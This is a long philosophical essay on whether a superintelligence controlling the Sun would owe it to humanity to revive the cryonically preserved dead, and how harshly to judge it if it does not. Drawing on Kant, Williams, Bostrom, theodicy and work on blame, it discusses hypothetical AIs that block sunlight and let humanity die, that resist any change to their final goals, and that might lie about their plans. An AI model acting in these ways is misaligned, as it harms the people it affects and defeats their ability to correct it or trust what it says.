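A mind might revive a few people it found interesting and leave the rest. The philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle in 2017, a version of which is whether that would be worse than reviving nobody. In Horton's puzzle, a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, or you can let it crush your arms and save either one child or both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice, but wrong to save only one, because you could save the other without further injury. If so, it seems to follow that someone who won't save both should save neither. That can't be right, since a child would die for no reason.

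Horton's solution is that what you may do depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you aren't willing to lose your arms for anyone, you may walk past. If you are willing to lose them for one child, you can't use your arms as an excuse for leaving the other, so you have to save both.

Pummer (2019) finds this odd in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two people could face the same building and both keep their arms, and only the one who had been willing to help would have done wrong. He doubts that scrooges are morally required to do less. On the view he questions, if reviving people required a real sacrifice, an indifferent superintelligence would do nothing wrong by leaving all 500 patients frozen, while a kinder mind that was ready to make the sacrifice for Hilda would have to revive everyone.

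Pummer instead argues that even if doing nothing is permissible and saving only one person is wrong, it doesn't follow that you should save neither if you won't save both. Suppose one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either will drop you to your death in a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press anything, but if you do press a button, it is wrong not to save the foot as well. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't save the foot that they must therefore let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you should save everyone or no one, but that if you aren't going to save everyone, you may still do the next best thing.

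Both solutions are for cases where helping requires a great sacrifice. Pummer thinks that if you could save the two children without sacrificing anything, you ought to save both, and if you don't, you ought at least to save one. The solar mind's position is much closer to this case. Reviving patients would not require a sacrifice like losing its arms, so it ought to revive all the patients it can, and reviving some would be better than reviving none.

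The puzzle does show what the mind would owe after it had made the main effort. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that the rescuer is permitted to stand back only to protect her arms. If she rushes into the building anyway, she has already given them up, so she has a duty to save both children. The hard part of reviving a frozen patient is probably inventing the method. A mind that had invented it and woken 499 people could not reasonably claim that waking Hilda was too much trouble, though it would have a good reason to leave her if her brain was ruined or she had refused revival.

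The mind would not therefore have to revive the farmer, because the method that works on a frozen brain does nothing for a man who has no brain left. How far the puzzle extends beyond collapsing buildings is disputed. *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an ‘all or nothing’ problem* rejects an attempt to apply it to women who are expecting twins and want only one child. The puzzle applies when a single sacrifice is enough to save everyone, but different groups of the dead would usually need different kinds of work.

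Turchin's plan to re-run the whole of history is an exception, because the mind would simulate everybody together. If it then woke the kings and poets, keeping the farmhands instead of deleting them would take very little more work. If the farmhands were conscious, the mind would also have put them through their hard lives, so it would owe them much more than a passer-by owes a child drowning in a pond.

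### Whether we should pay for preservation now

A superintelligence can revive well-preserved people only if somebody preserves them first, which at present means human families, companies and governments. Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, notes that other philosophers have defended signing up for cryonics as permissible and sensible for people who can afford it, and asks why everyone else should miss out. Governments could pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it. Thau constructs an argument for such policies from a general principle of beneficence, the duty to do good to others. An argument of this kind needs at least four premises:

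1. Governments ought to do their citizens a great good when they can do so at a reasonable price.
2. A much longer life would be a great good for most people.
3. Preservation gives people a real chance of a much longer life.
4. The price is reasonable, and no other objection outweighs the benefit.

*Cryonics for all?* argues that respect for people's choices counts in favour of such policies, even compulsory preservation. This is easy to accept for a subsidy, since people who can't afford preservation can't choose it, and those who die without it can't later choose to live. It is much harder to accept when people are forced to undergo a procedure they have refused.

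Thau also considers the objections that preservation would cost too much and lead to overpopulation, and finds neither decisive. The cost per revival depends heavily on the odds. At Sparks Brain Preservation's price of $45,000, with the doctors' median estimate of a 25.5 percent chance that a brain retains enough information and an invented 10 percent chance that somebody then revives the patient, each person revived would cost about $1.8 million. This is poor value if the patient lives for another 20 years, because the best charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. If the patient lives for another thousand years, it is about $1,800 a year, and health services in rich countries regularly pay ten times as much for an extra year of good health. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) similarly asks whether cryonics is a luxury or the most cost-effective life-saving treatment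 anyone could develop, and suggests that the answer will decide whether spending public money on it is permissible or perhaps mandatory.

Preserving the roughly 60 million people who die each year would cost $2.7 trillion a year at that price, though the price would presumably fall if clinics treated millions of patients. A government that accepted the argument could start by subsidizing the few people who want preservation.

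Thau thinks the most serious objection is that whoever revives the patients might make them suffer. A government that pays for preservation is sending its citizens to strangers it knows nothing about and can't inspect, and it can't bring anyone back. This danger, which Story described as a trap, weakens the third premise, because a chance of a longer life is worth much less if that life might be terrible.

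This objection is weaker for the solar mind, which would revive Hilda itself. It would know whether it meant to treat her well, and it could ensure that she was free to die again. A government deciding today whether to preserve someone can't be sure of either. The duty to revive someone who has already been preserved could therefore be stronger than the duty to preserve them.

### Why there might be no duty

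Some people who would welcome the return of the dead still think that reviving them would be good but not required. One argument for this view draws on a suggestion by the philosopher J. O. Urmson, which Singer reports, that duties forbid behaviour that would make it intolerable for people to live together. A society can't function if its members kill and steal, but every society so far has functioned without reviving anybody. Singer replies that Urmson's suggestion may explain why people distinguish duty from charity where they do, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Societies also functioned for a long time without helping foreigners in a famine.

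Urmson and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick also thought a basic moral code should not go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, because people who find it impossible may give up on all of it. This is a sensible worry about humans, but a duty to revive Hilda would not discourage a mind that could do it with a trillionth of its resources.

Another defence is that if the mind really owns its resources, perhaps it may use them however it likes, even when sharing them would require no significant sacrifice. Pummer allows that people may have such a prerogative over their property, but thinks it must have limits. Thomas Aquinas went further in a passage that Singer quotes, holding that whatever someone has "in superabundance" is owed by natural right to the poor. A mind with the whole output of a star would have a far greater superabundance than anyone in Aquinas's time.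 It is also unclear how the mind came to own the Sun, since eight billion people were already using some of its light.

The point that the dead are in no hurry is harder to dismiss. Suppose you are on your way to make a donation that will save two lives, and you pass a drowning child. If you stop, you will be too late to make the donation. Many people think you should stop, even though you would save one life instead of two. If they are right, the duty to rescue someone in an emergency must be separate from the general duty to do good, and stronger. Hilda can wait another century without feeling anything, so she is not in an emergency and may be owed only the weaker duty. Kant thought that this duty required people to make the good of others one of their aims, but left them some freedom over when and how much to help.

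This is a good argument for letting the mind choose when to revive her. It would have good reason to help the living first and to perfect the procedure before trying it on her. But a helper who could always act tomorrow might never act, and at some point leaving her in storage would amount to refusing to revive her. Some defenders of Kant's view reply that a person who refuses to help even when helping requires almost no sacrifice hasn't really made other people's good one of their aims. Waiting also carries some risk. If each tank had a one in a thousand chance of failing every year, about half the patients would be lost after 700 years.

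Living people seem to have a stronger claim than Hilda. They can suffer, they have plans under way, and others depend on them. While an AI had only Earth's industry to work with, it might have to choose between feeding people and experimenting on frozen brains, and it should feed people. Once it controlled the Sun, it would seldom have to choose, because keeping everyone's body going would leave practically all of the Sun's output for other things, including Hilda.

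The conflict with future people is more serious, because there could be any number of them. The 380 terawatts that might go into reviving one patient could power nearly four trillion human bodies while the work lasted. Someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible could therefore argue that reviving her is a large sacrifice. On Singer's strong principle, the mind might then have no duty to her, since it would be giving up something of comparable importance.

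Few people would accept this reasoning from a man who let the child in the pond drown because he was saving his money to have a large family. Scanlon's test for principles helps explain why. The child could reasonably reject a principle that let him walk past, while the children he never has will never exist to object. If Hilda counts as someone who can still be saved, she has the same sort of complaint as the child.

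People who will exist whatever happens to Hilda are in a different position, because they will have complaints if the mind has used up what they need. The mind would have to reserve enough for them before it used anything to revive the dead. At 100 watts each, that would be easy for a very long time. If their numbers kept growing by 1 percent a year, they would eventually need more power than the Sun could supply, but leaving Hilda in her tank would not delay that by even a second.

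## How harshly to judge a being that could help and does not

If the duty of easy rescue requires anyone to wake Hilda, it requires the solar mind to, because only the mind can wake her and it could do so with very little effort. But this assumes that the mind can have duties. Nobody thinks the Sun has a duty to keep shining, although we would all die if it stopped. A superintelligence, unlike the Sun, can reason, but philosophers disagree about whether being able to reason is enough to have duties.

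In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that moral laws bind every rational being, human or not, whatever it wants. A student who wants to be a surgeon has to learn anatomy only as long as she keeps that ambition, but Kant thought nobody could escape a moral requirement by giving up a goal. His test is whether you could will that everyone acted on the same principle as you. A prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides that it is no concern of his fails the test. He couldn't will a world in which nobody helps anybody, because sooner or later he will need help himself.

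The solar mind might pass this test. It has no rivals and may never need anyone's help, so it could will such a world and lose nothing. Kant also says we must treat rational beings as ends in themselves, which seems to rule out letting them die for a little extra energy. But his argument starts from the claim that every rational being regards its own existence as an end, and the solar mind may not. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI might value its own survival only as a means to its goals.

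Bernard Williams rejected Kant's approach. He argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound thinking could lead them to it from what they already care about. He imagined telling a man who treats his wife badly that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and the man sincerely replying that he doesn't care. Williams would call this man selfish and brutal. But he thought it false that the man had a reason to treat her better if nothing he cared about would lead him to do so. One of Bostrom's imaginary AIs wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. On Williams's view, it would have no reason to save eight billion people unless they could help it count.

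A duty might still apply to the sand-counter. Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette apply even to people who think them silly, so a guest who doesn't care about manners can still be rude. Similarly, we could say that the sand-counter acts wrongly while admitting that it has no reason to act otherwise. That would let us judge it, but would not give us an argument that could change its plans.

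Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This doesn't refute Kant, because by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent who understood them. A superintelligence could plan better than anyone else and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts.

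*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, as one of four possible weak points in that framework. If they do, a mind that can prove new theorems might also discover that it ought to save us. But Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to stop their own final goals from changing. An agent whose goal is to count sand would count less of it if it came to care about people, so it would try to prevent that change.

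Kant and Bostrom could therefore both be right. If they are, the sand-counter may not be bound by morality at all, because Kant's laws bind rational beings and the sand-counter is only intelligent. Kant's claim applies more strongly to an AI that learned from human writing and can follow a moral argument to its conclusion, but still acts as it had already planned.

### Bad results, bad character and blame

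If the mind blocks the sunlight and everyone dies, that is terrible whether or not the mind has any duties, just as it would be if an asteroid did it. People who call the mind a monster usually mean more than that the outcome is terrible. They may mean that the mind has a bad character or that it is to blame, and these claims need different evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. A fault is attributable to someone if their behaviour comes from their own values and so shows what they stand for. Holding them accountable also means making demands of them and treating them worse if they don't comply, so it has to be fair to them, while a description of their character only has to be accurate.

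In a story by Susan Wolf, an evil dictator brings up his son JoJo to be like him. JoJo grows up to imprison and torture his subjects, and he is glad to be the sort of person he is. His cruelty is his own, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

Training could shape an AI's values as the dictator shaped JoJo's. The AI didn't choose the company that built it or the behaviour its trainers rewarded. But Wolf excuses JoJo only because he can't tell right from wrong, and a superintelligence could surely learn what people mean by those words.

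### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths may be the nearest human example of a being that knows the moral rules and doesn't care about them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes a disagreement among philosophers that bears on whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Some think people are responsible if they can reason about their actions and govern their own conduct. Others think people must also be able to grasp and respond to distinctly moral reasons, which psychopaths may be unable to do.

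Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) reviews experiments on what psychopaths understand. Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventions. They say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but hitting someone isn't. In a small study of prisoners, psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction and tended to say that nobody could waive any of the rules. In a later study, the researchers told participants that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then sorted the acts as well as anyone else, and intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in scores.

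Levy thinks the later study measured how well people know how others use moral words. An anthropologist can know this about a culture whose morals she rejects. A superintelligence would presumably get a perfect score, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it saw any reason not to hurt people.

Levy's main argument for excusing psychopaths is that intending harm to a person as a person requires understanding what persons are and what makes them valuable. Psychopaths have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future, so they don't properly grasp what they are taking from someone whose future they destroy. Levy compares their acts to harming an animal that isn't a person. It is still harm, but he thinks it deserves much less blame.

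This excuse fits the solar mind badly, because it could describe the thirty years Hilda was looking forward to in more detail than she could. But if the mind had never felt pain or hoped for anything, it might know all about her hopes without understanding why losing them was bad, just as someone blind from birth can know the wavelength of red light without knowing what red looks like.

Attributionists, such as T. M. Scanlon, think someone who completely disregards his victims is to blame for that disregard, even if nobody could expect him to see that he was doing wrong. Some of them regard blame as a form of protest, and people can protest against a tyrant who will never listen. They have a point, because not caring about your victims seems too easy an excuse. Their critics reply that this makes blame little more than a low opinion of someone. Watson thought blame was partly a message, which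 loses its point if the other person can't understand it.

An indifferent AI therefore deserves a harsh description more clearly than it deserves blame. It puts sand before people, and if it has values, they are its own. Whether people should also resent it depends on whether it can understand their complaint, and they may never find out. Its builders are easier to judge. If they understood the danger and went ahead carelessly, they are to blame.

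A humane mind that leaves Hilda in her tank has fewer excuses than an indifferent one. It values her life, so even Williams would say it has a reason to wake her, and it can understand a complaint. If it never gets round to waking her, it is to blame. So the kinder mind may be more to blame than the indifferent one, just as a doctor who forgets a patient is more to blame than a crocodile that eats one, even though anyone would rather be left with the doctor.

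| Who fails to help | Character | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| A tide | None | None |
| An AI that can't grasp why people matter | Cold, if it has values at all | Probably none, though attributionists may disagree |
| An AI that grasps it and isn't moved | Callous | Probably, though some philosophers would excuse it |
| A humane mind that keeps putting it off | Kind but negligent | Yes |
| A humane mind with a good enough reason | Kind | None |

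From the outside, a humane mind with a good reason for doing nothing could look exactly like a mind that didn't care.

### The fawn in the forest

Religious thinkers have faced this difficulty for centuries, because they believe in a perfectly good God who could prevent terrible suffering and often doesn't. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, returns to an example he first used in 1979. Lightning starts a forest fire that burns a fawn horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for five days before it dies. Nobody's free choice caused this, and an all-powerful being could easily have prevented it. Rowe calls an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad. He then argues:

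1. There are probably pointless evils, such as the fawn's suffering.
2. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
3. So God probably does not exist.

Believers could reject the second premise by adopting Mark Murphy's view that even a perfect being need not promote its creatures' good, but most of the debate has been about the first premise. Stephen Wykstra attacked it in 1984. If you look in a garage and see no dog, you can conclude that there isn't one, but you can't conclude the same about fleas, because you wouldn't see them even if they were there. Wykstra thinks God's reasons are like the fleas. A being that knew everything would know of goods that we can't imagine, so even if there were a good reason for the fawn's agony, we should expect not to see it.

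The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares our position to that of a beginner watching a chess grandmaster. The beginner knows the grandmaster wants to win but can't see how each move helps, and some moves may look like mistakes.

A superintelligence could defend itself in the same way, and in one respect the defence suits it better than God. Rowe finds it baffling that an all-powerful being would need the fawn to suffer for five days rather than four, but the solar mind has to obey the laws of physics, so it may face real dilemmas. For example, it might have found that repaired brains develop an agonising disease after a century, and be looking for a cure before it wakes anyone else.

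But we have less reason to trust a superintelligence than a believer has to trust God. Rowe concedes that someone with strong independent grounds for believing in a perfectly good God can conclude that God has some justification for the fawn's suffering. Few people would start with that much confidence in a superintelligence. They are more like a beginner who isn't sure the grandmaster is trying to win, and so can't assume that a strange move is a good one. The sand-counter also has reasons we might never guess, but they concern sand rather than anyone's welfare.

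Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the mind is equally likely to be humane or indifferent. An indifferent mind has a 99 percent chance of leaving the frozen patients alone for a thousand years, and a humane mind has a 10 percent chance of having a good reason to do the same. If a thousand years pass and nobody wakes, the chance that the mind is humane falls to 9 percent. If a humane mind instead had a 50 percent chance of having a good hidden reason, the figure would fall only to 34 percent. Someone who had somehow checked the mind's goals and started out 99 percent sure that it was humane would still be 91 percent sure, even if the chance of a hidden reason were only 10 percent.

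Believers often say that we understand God's reasons as little as a sick child understands why her parents have left her in hospital with strangers. Rowe thinks this comparison hurts their case. Loving parents do everything they can to comfort a child in hospital, and they don't go on holiday while she is ill. Many people have suffered horribly without any sense of God's love, so Rowe says that God "has been on holiday for centuries". Defenders of hidden reasons reply that God's silence may have one too.

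Rowe's point about comfort gives people a practical way to judge a superintelligence. The superintelligence couldn't comfort Hilda, who feels nothing, but it could tell those who miss her that it had a reason to wait, even if the reason was too complicated to explain. If it could talk to everyone and still let those people die without telling them anything, it would be acting much more like a mind that didn't care.

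### Whether hidden reasons would excuse anything

If a hidden reason could justify the fawn's agony, it is hard to think of anything one couldn't justify. Almeida and Oppy (2003) argue in *Sceptical theism and evidential arguments from evil* that this way of thinking would undermine ordinary moral reasoning. If you find a child drowning, you can't see any good purpose in her death, but if you accept Wykstra's argument, you can't conclude from this that there is none. A believer who is sure that God has a reason for everything might even leave her in the water.

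Bergmann and Rea's *In defence of sceptical theism* (2005) defends the view against this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some believers say that God has commanded them to help, so they know what to do without knowing God's reasons. Others think the good may lie in God's not interfering, rather than in the suffering itself. For example, a parent who doesn't force her son to do his homework gives him the chance to become more responsible, although the bad mark he gets does nobody any good. A third reply is that what God should do may depend on very different considerations from what we should do.

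The third reply lets us keep our ordinary duties and also limits how far the argument excuses a superintelligence. A superintelligence may have a good reason for leaving people to die, so we can't be certain that it did wrong, but that possibility doesn't show that it did right. Similarly, a surgeon who refuses to say why she stopped an operation halfway through may have had a good reason, but the hospital would still want to investigate.

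People can't excuse everything the solar mind does by appealing to hidden reasons and still rely on what it says. Critics of Wykstra's approach point out that God might have an unseen reason to deceive us, perhaps about the age of the Earth or the promise of an afterlife. Suppose the solar mind tells the living that it will wake their dead as soon as this is safe. If it may have hidden reasons for leaving people dead, it may also have hidden reasons for lying about whether it will wake them.

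### Makers who let us suffer

If we live in a simulation, we may already be in the power of beings who could help us and don't. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, summarises Bostrom's argument that this is a serious possibility. If simulated people can be conscious, at least one of three things is true: hardly any civilisations become advanced enough to simulate their ancestors, those that do have little interest in it, or most people with experiences like ours are simulated.

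Dainton, in *Natural evil*, uses the idea that we live in a simulation to explain why a good God would allow earthquakes and diseases. They would be the work of whoever wrote the program, and God might allow them, as God allows murder, to leave people free to choose. Crummett claims only that this explanation avoids some serious problems with blaming demons or the sin of Adam and Eve, not that it is more plausible overall. For example, animals were suffering for hundreds of millions of years before there were any humans to sin. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that natural evil commits believers to a conclusion they won't like, that God did not design our universe and it is most likely a computer simulation.

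Crummett says our makers might be malicious, indifferent or merely reckless. They might not have realised that we would be conscious, though they must have known there was some chance. The solar mind wouldn't have even this excuse if it carried out Turchin's plan to bring back the dead by re-running history. It would put people through plagues that looked natural to them, knowing they were conscious because the plan's purpose was to bring conscious people back.

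Philosophy Bear, in *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, imagines how a simulator might defend herself. She has limited computing power, and her funders want research, not a paradise. She has made sure that every life in the simulation is worth living, perhaps by adding an afterlife for people whose time on Earth was worse than nothing. She argues that she has wronged no one, because if she had created only blissful lives, she would have lost her funding and nobody in the simulation would have existed.

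This defence would excuse too much. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child to sell it as a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed and may find life worth living, but the couple's act still seems very wrong. The simulator's best excuse is that she has limited resources, and a mind that controls a star could hardly claim that.

*Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* also suggests that our makers might share Fedorov's wish to bring back everyone who has ever lived, and that running people's lives again might be the only way to recreate them. That purpose would be humane, but it could justify the suffering only if the people who woke up afterwards really were the people who had died.

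Powerful beings could also be guilty without having created us or interfered with us. In a story from *The Omission Theodicy* (2025), aliens who evolved without much suffering realise that life on other planets may be far less lucky. Some propose travelling to those planets to guide evolution there. Others call the idea far-fetched, object to the great expense, or say that interfering would be wrong in principle. They never go, and life on Earth evolves with parasites, disease and fawns burned in forest fires. The story treats the aliens as culpable, like parents who neglect a child. Such neglect would also explain why happiness and misery seem to be distributed without any plan, kind or cruel.

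### How people use their own power

The aliens in that story fail to help because they care mostly about what happens near home, and *The Omission Theodicy* says we share this habit. It adds that if earlier generations had earnestly tried to use their talents for the common good, we could probably now prevent much of the suffering that nature causes.

People also pass up very cheap chances to be merciful. The egg industry kills about seven billion male chicks a year, soon after they hatch, because they can't lay eggs and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries can avoid this by testing the sex of eggs before the chicks develop, which adds a cent or two to the price of each egg sold. Germany has banned the killing, but most countries haven't. People do more for distant strangers, but less than one might hope. In 2024, rich countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national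 income in official aid, less than half of the 0.7 percent target the United Nations set in 1970.

Yudkowsky says in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that he didn't mean his comparison of a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault as moral criticism. Such criticism would also apply to most people who have $77 to spare. So anyone who condemns the superintelligence for letting us die should be able to say how it differs from us.

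One difference is the size of the sacrifice. Someone with $100,000 who spends $5,000 to save a stranger's life gives up a twentieth of what they own. That is fifty billion times the share the solar mind would give up if it used a trillionth of its resources to wake Hilda. This makes the mind's refusal harder to excuse than most people's failure to give more to charity, but it does little to excuse us over the chicks.

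People usually defend how we treat chicks by saying that a chick matters far less than a person. Most people rank humans above chickens because humans can plan their lives, understand death and ask for mercy, not just because humans are cleverer. We could still do all this no matter how clever somebody else became, so the solar mind could not use the same defence by claiming to be further above us than we are above chickens. Similarly, a brilliant physicist has no more right to kill a slow learner than anyone else has. But a chicken can suffer without having any plans, so this argument doesn't justify hurting chickens to save a cent.

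Comparing the mind with ourselves could make us gentler towards the mind or harsher towards people, and the case for being harsher is better, at least about what people do. Someone who buys cheap eggs can say she never thought about the chicks and everybody else does the same. These excuses are poor but count for something. The solar mind could use neither, since it has no neighbours to copy and knows exactly what will happen to the people it ignores.

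### Whether hypocrites can complain

Even if the mind has done wrong, people who treat weaker creatures badly may lack the authority to blame it. Philosophers call this authority "standing", and many think hypocrites lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several explanations. R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming people assumes that we are all equals, and that hypocrites deny this by exempting themselves from the blame they direct at others. Fritz and Miller similarly think that our right to blame others rests on the equality of persons, which hypocrites implicitly reject.

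On Fritz and Miller's account, someone who condemned the mind for ignoring the weak but saw nothing wrong in doing the same would lack the standing to blame it. They could regain that standing by blaming themselves as well. People's records also differ widely. Some give away much of what they earn or refuse to eat animals, and babies have not neglected anyone.

Patrick Todd objects that equality can't be the explanation. If a woman blames one colleague for being late and lets another off for no good reason, she doesn't treat them as equals, but she is inconsistent rather than hypocritical. Todd thinks some people lack standing to blame because they aren't committed enough to the values they accuse others of neglecting. On this account, the solar mind would have trouble answering our complaints by pointing to the chickens, because we could ask whether it had done anything to help chickens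 itself.

Other philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. Macalester Bell points out that people who are arrogant or petty in blaming someone don't clearly lose the right to do it, and that a hypocrite's blame can still persuade someone to behave better. Matt King thinks the hypocrite's mistake is attending to other people's faults when he should be attending to his own.

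None of these explanations makes the blamed person innocent. A burglar whose own house is burgled may look ridiculous when he complains, but the second burglar has still committed a crime. People also don't need standing to ask for help. If a drowning man who has never given to charity shouts for help, a passer-by who ignores him because of that record has still let him drown.

The mind might claim instead that it was letting us die because of what we had done to animals. It would then be punishing us and would have to show that we deserved it. If it punished us by blocking the sunlight, it would kill vegetarians, babies and the farmed chickens themselves, along with factory farmers.
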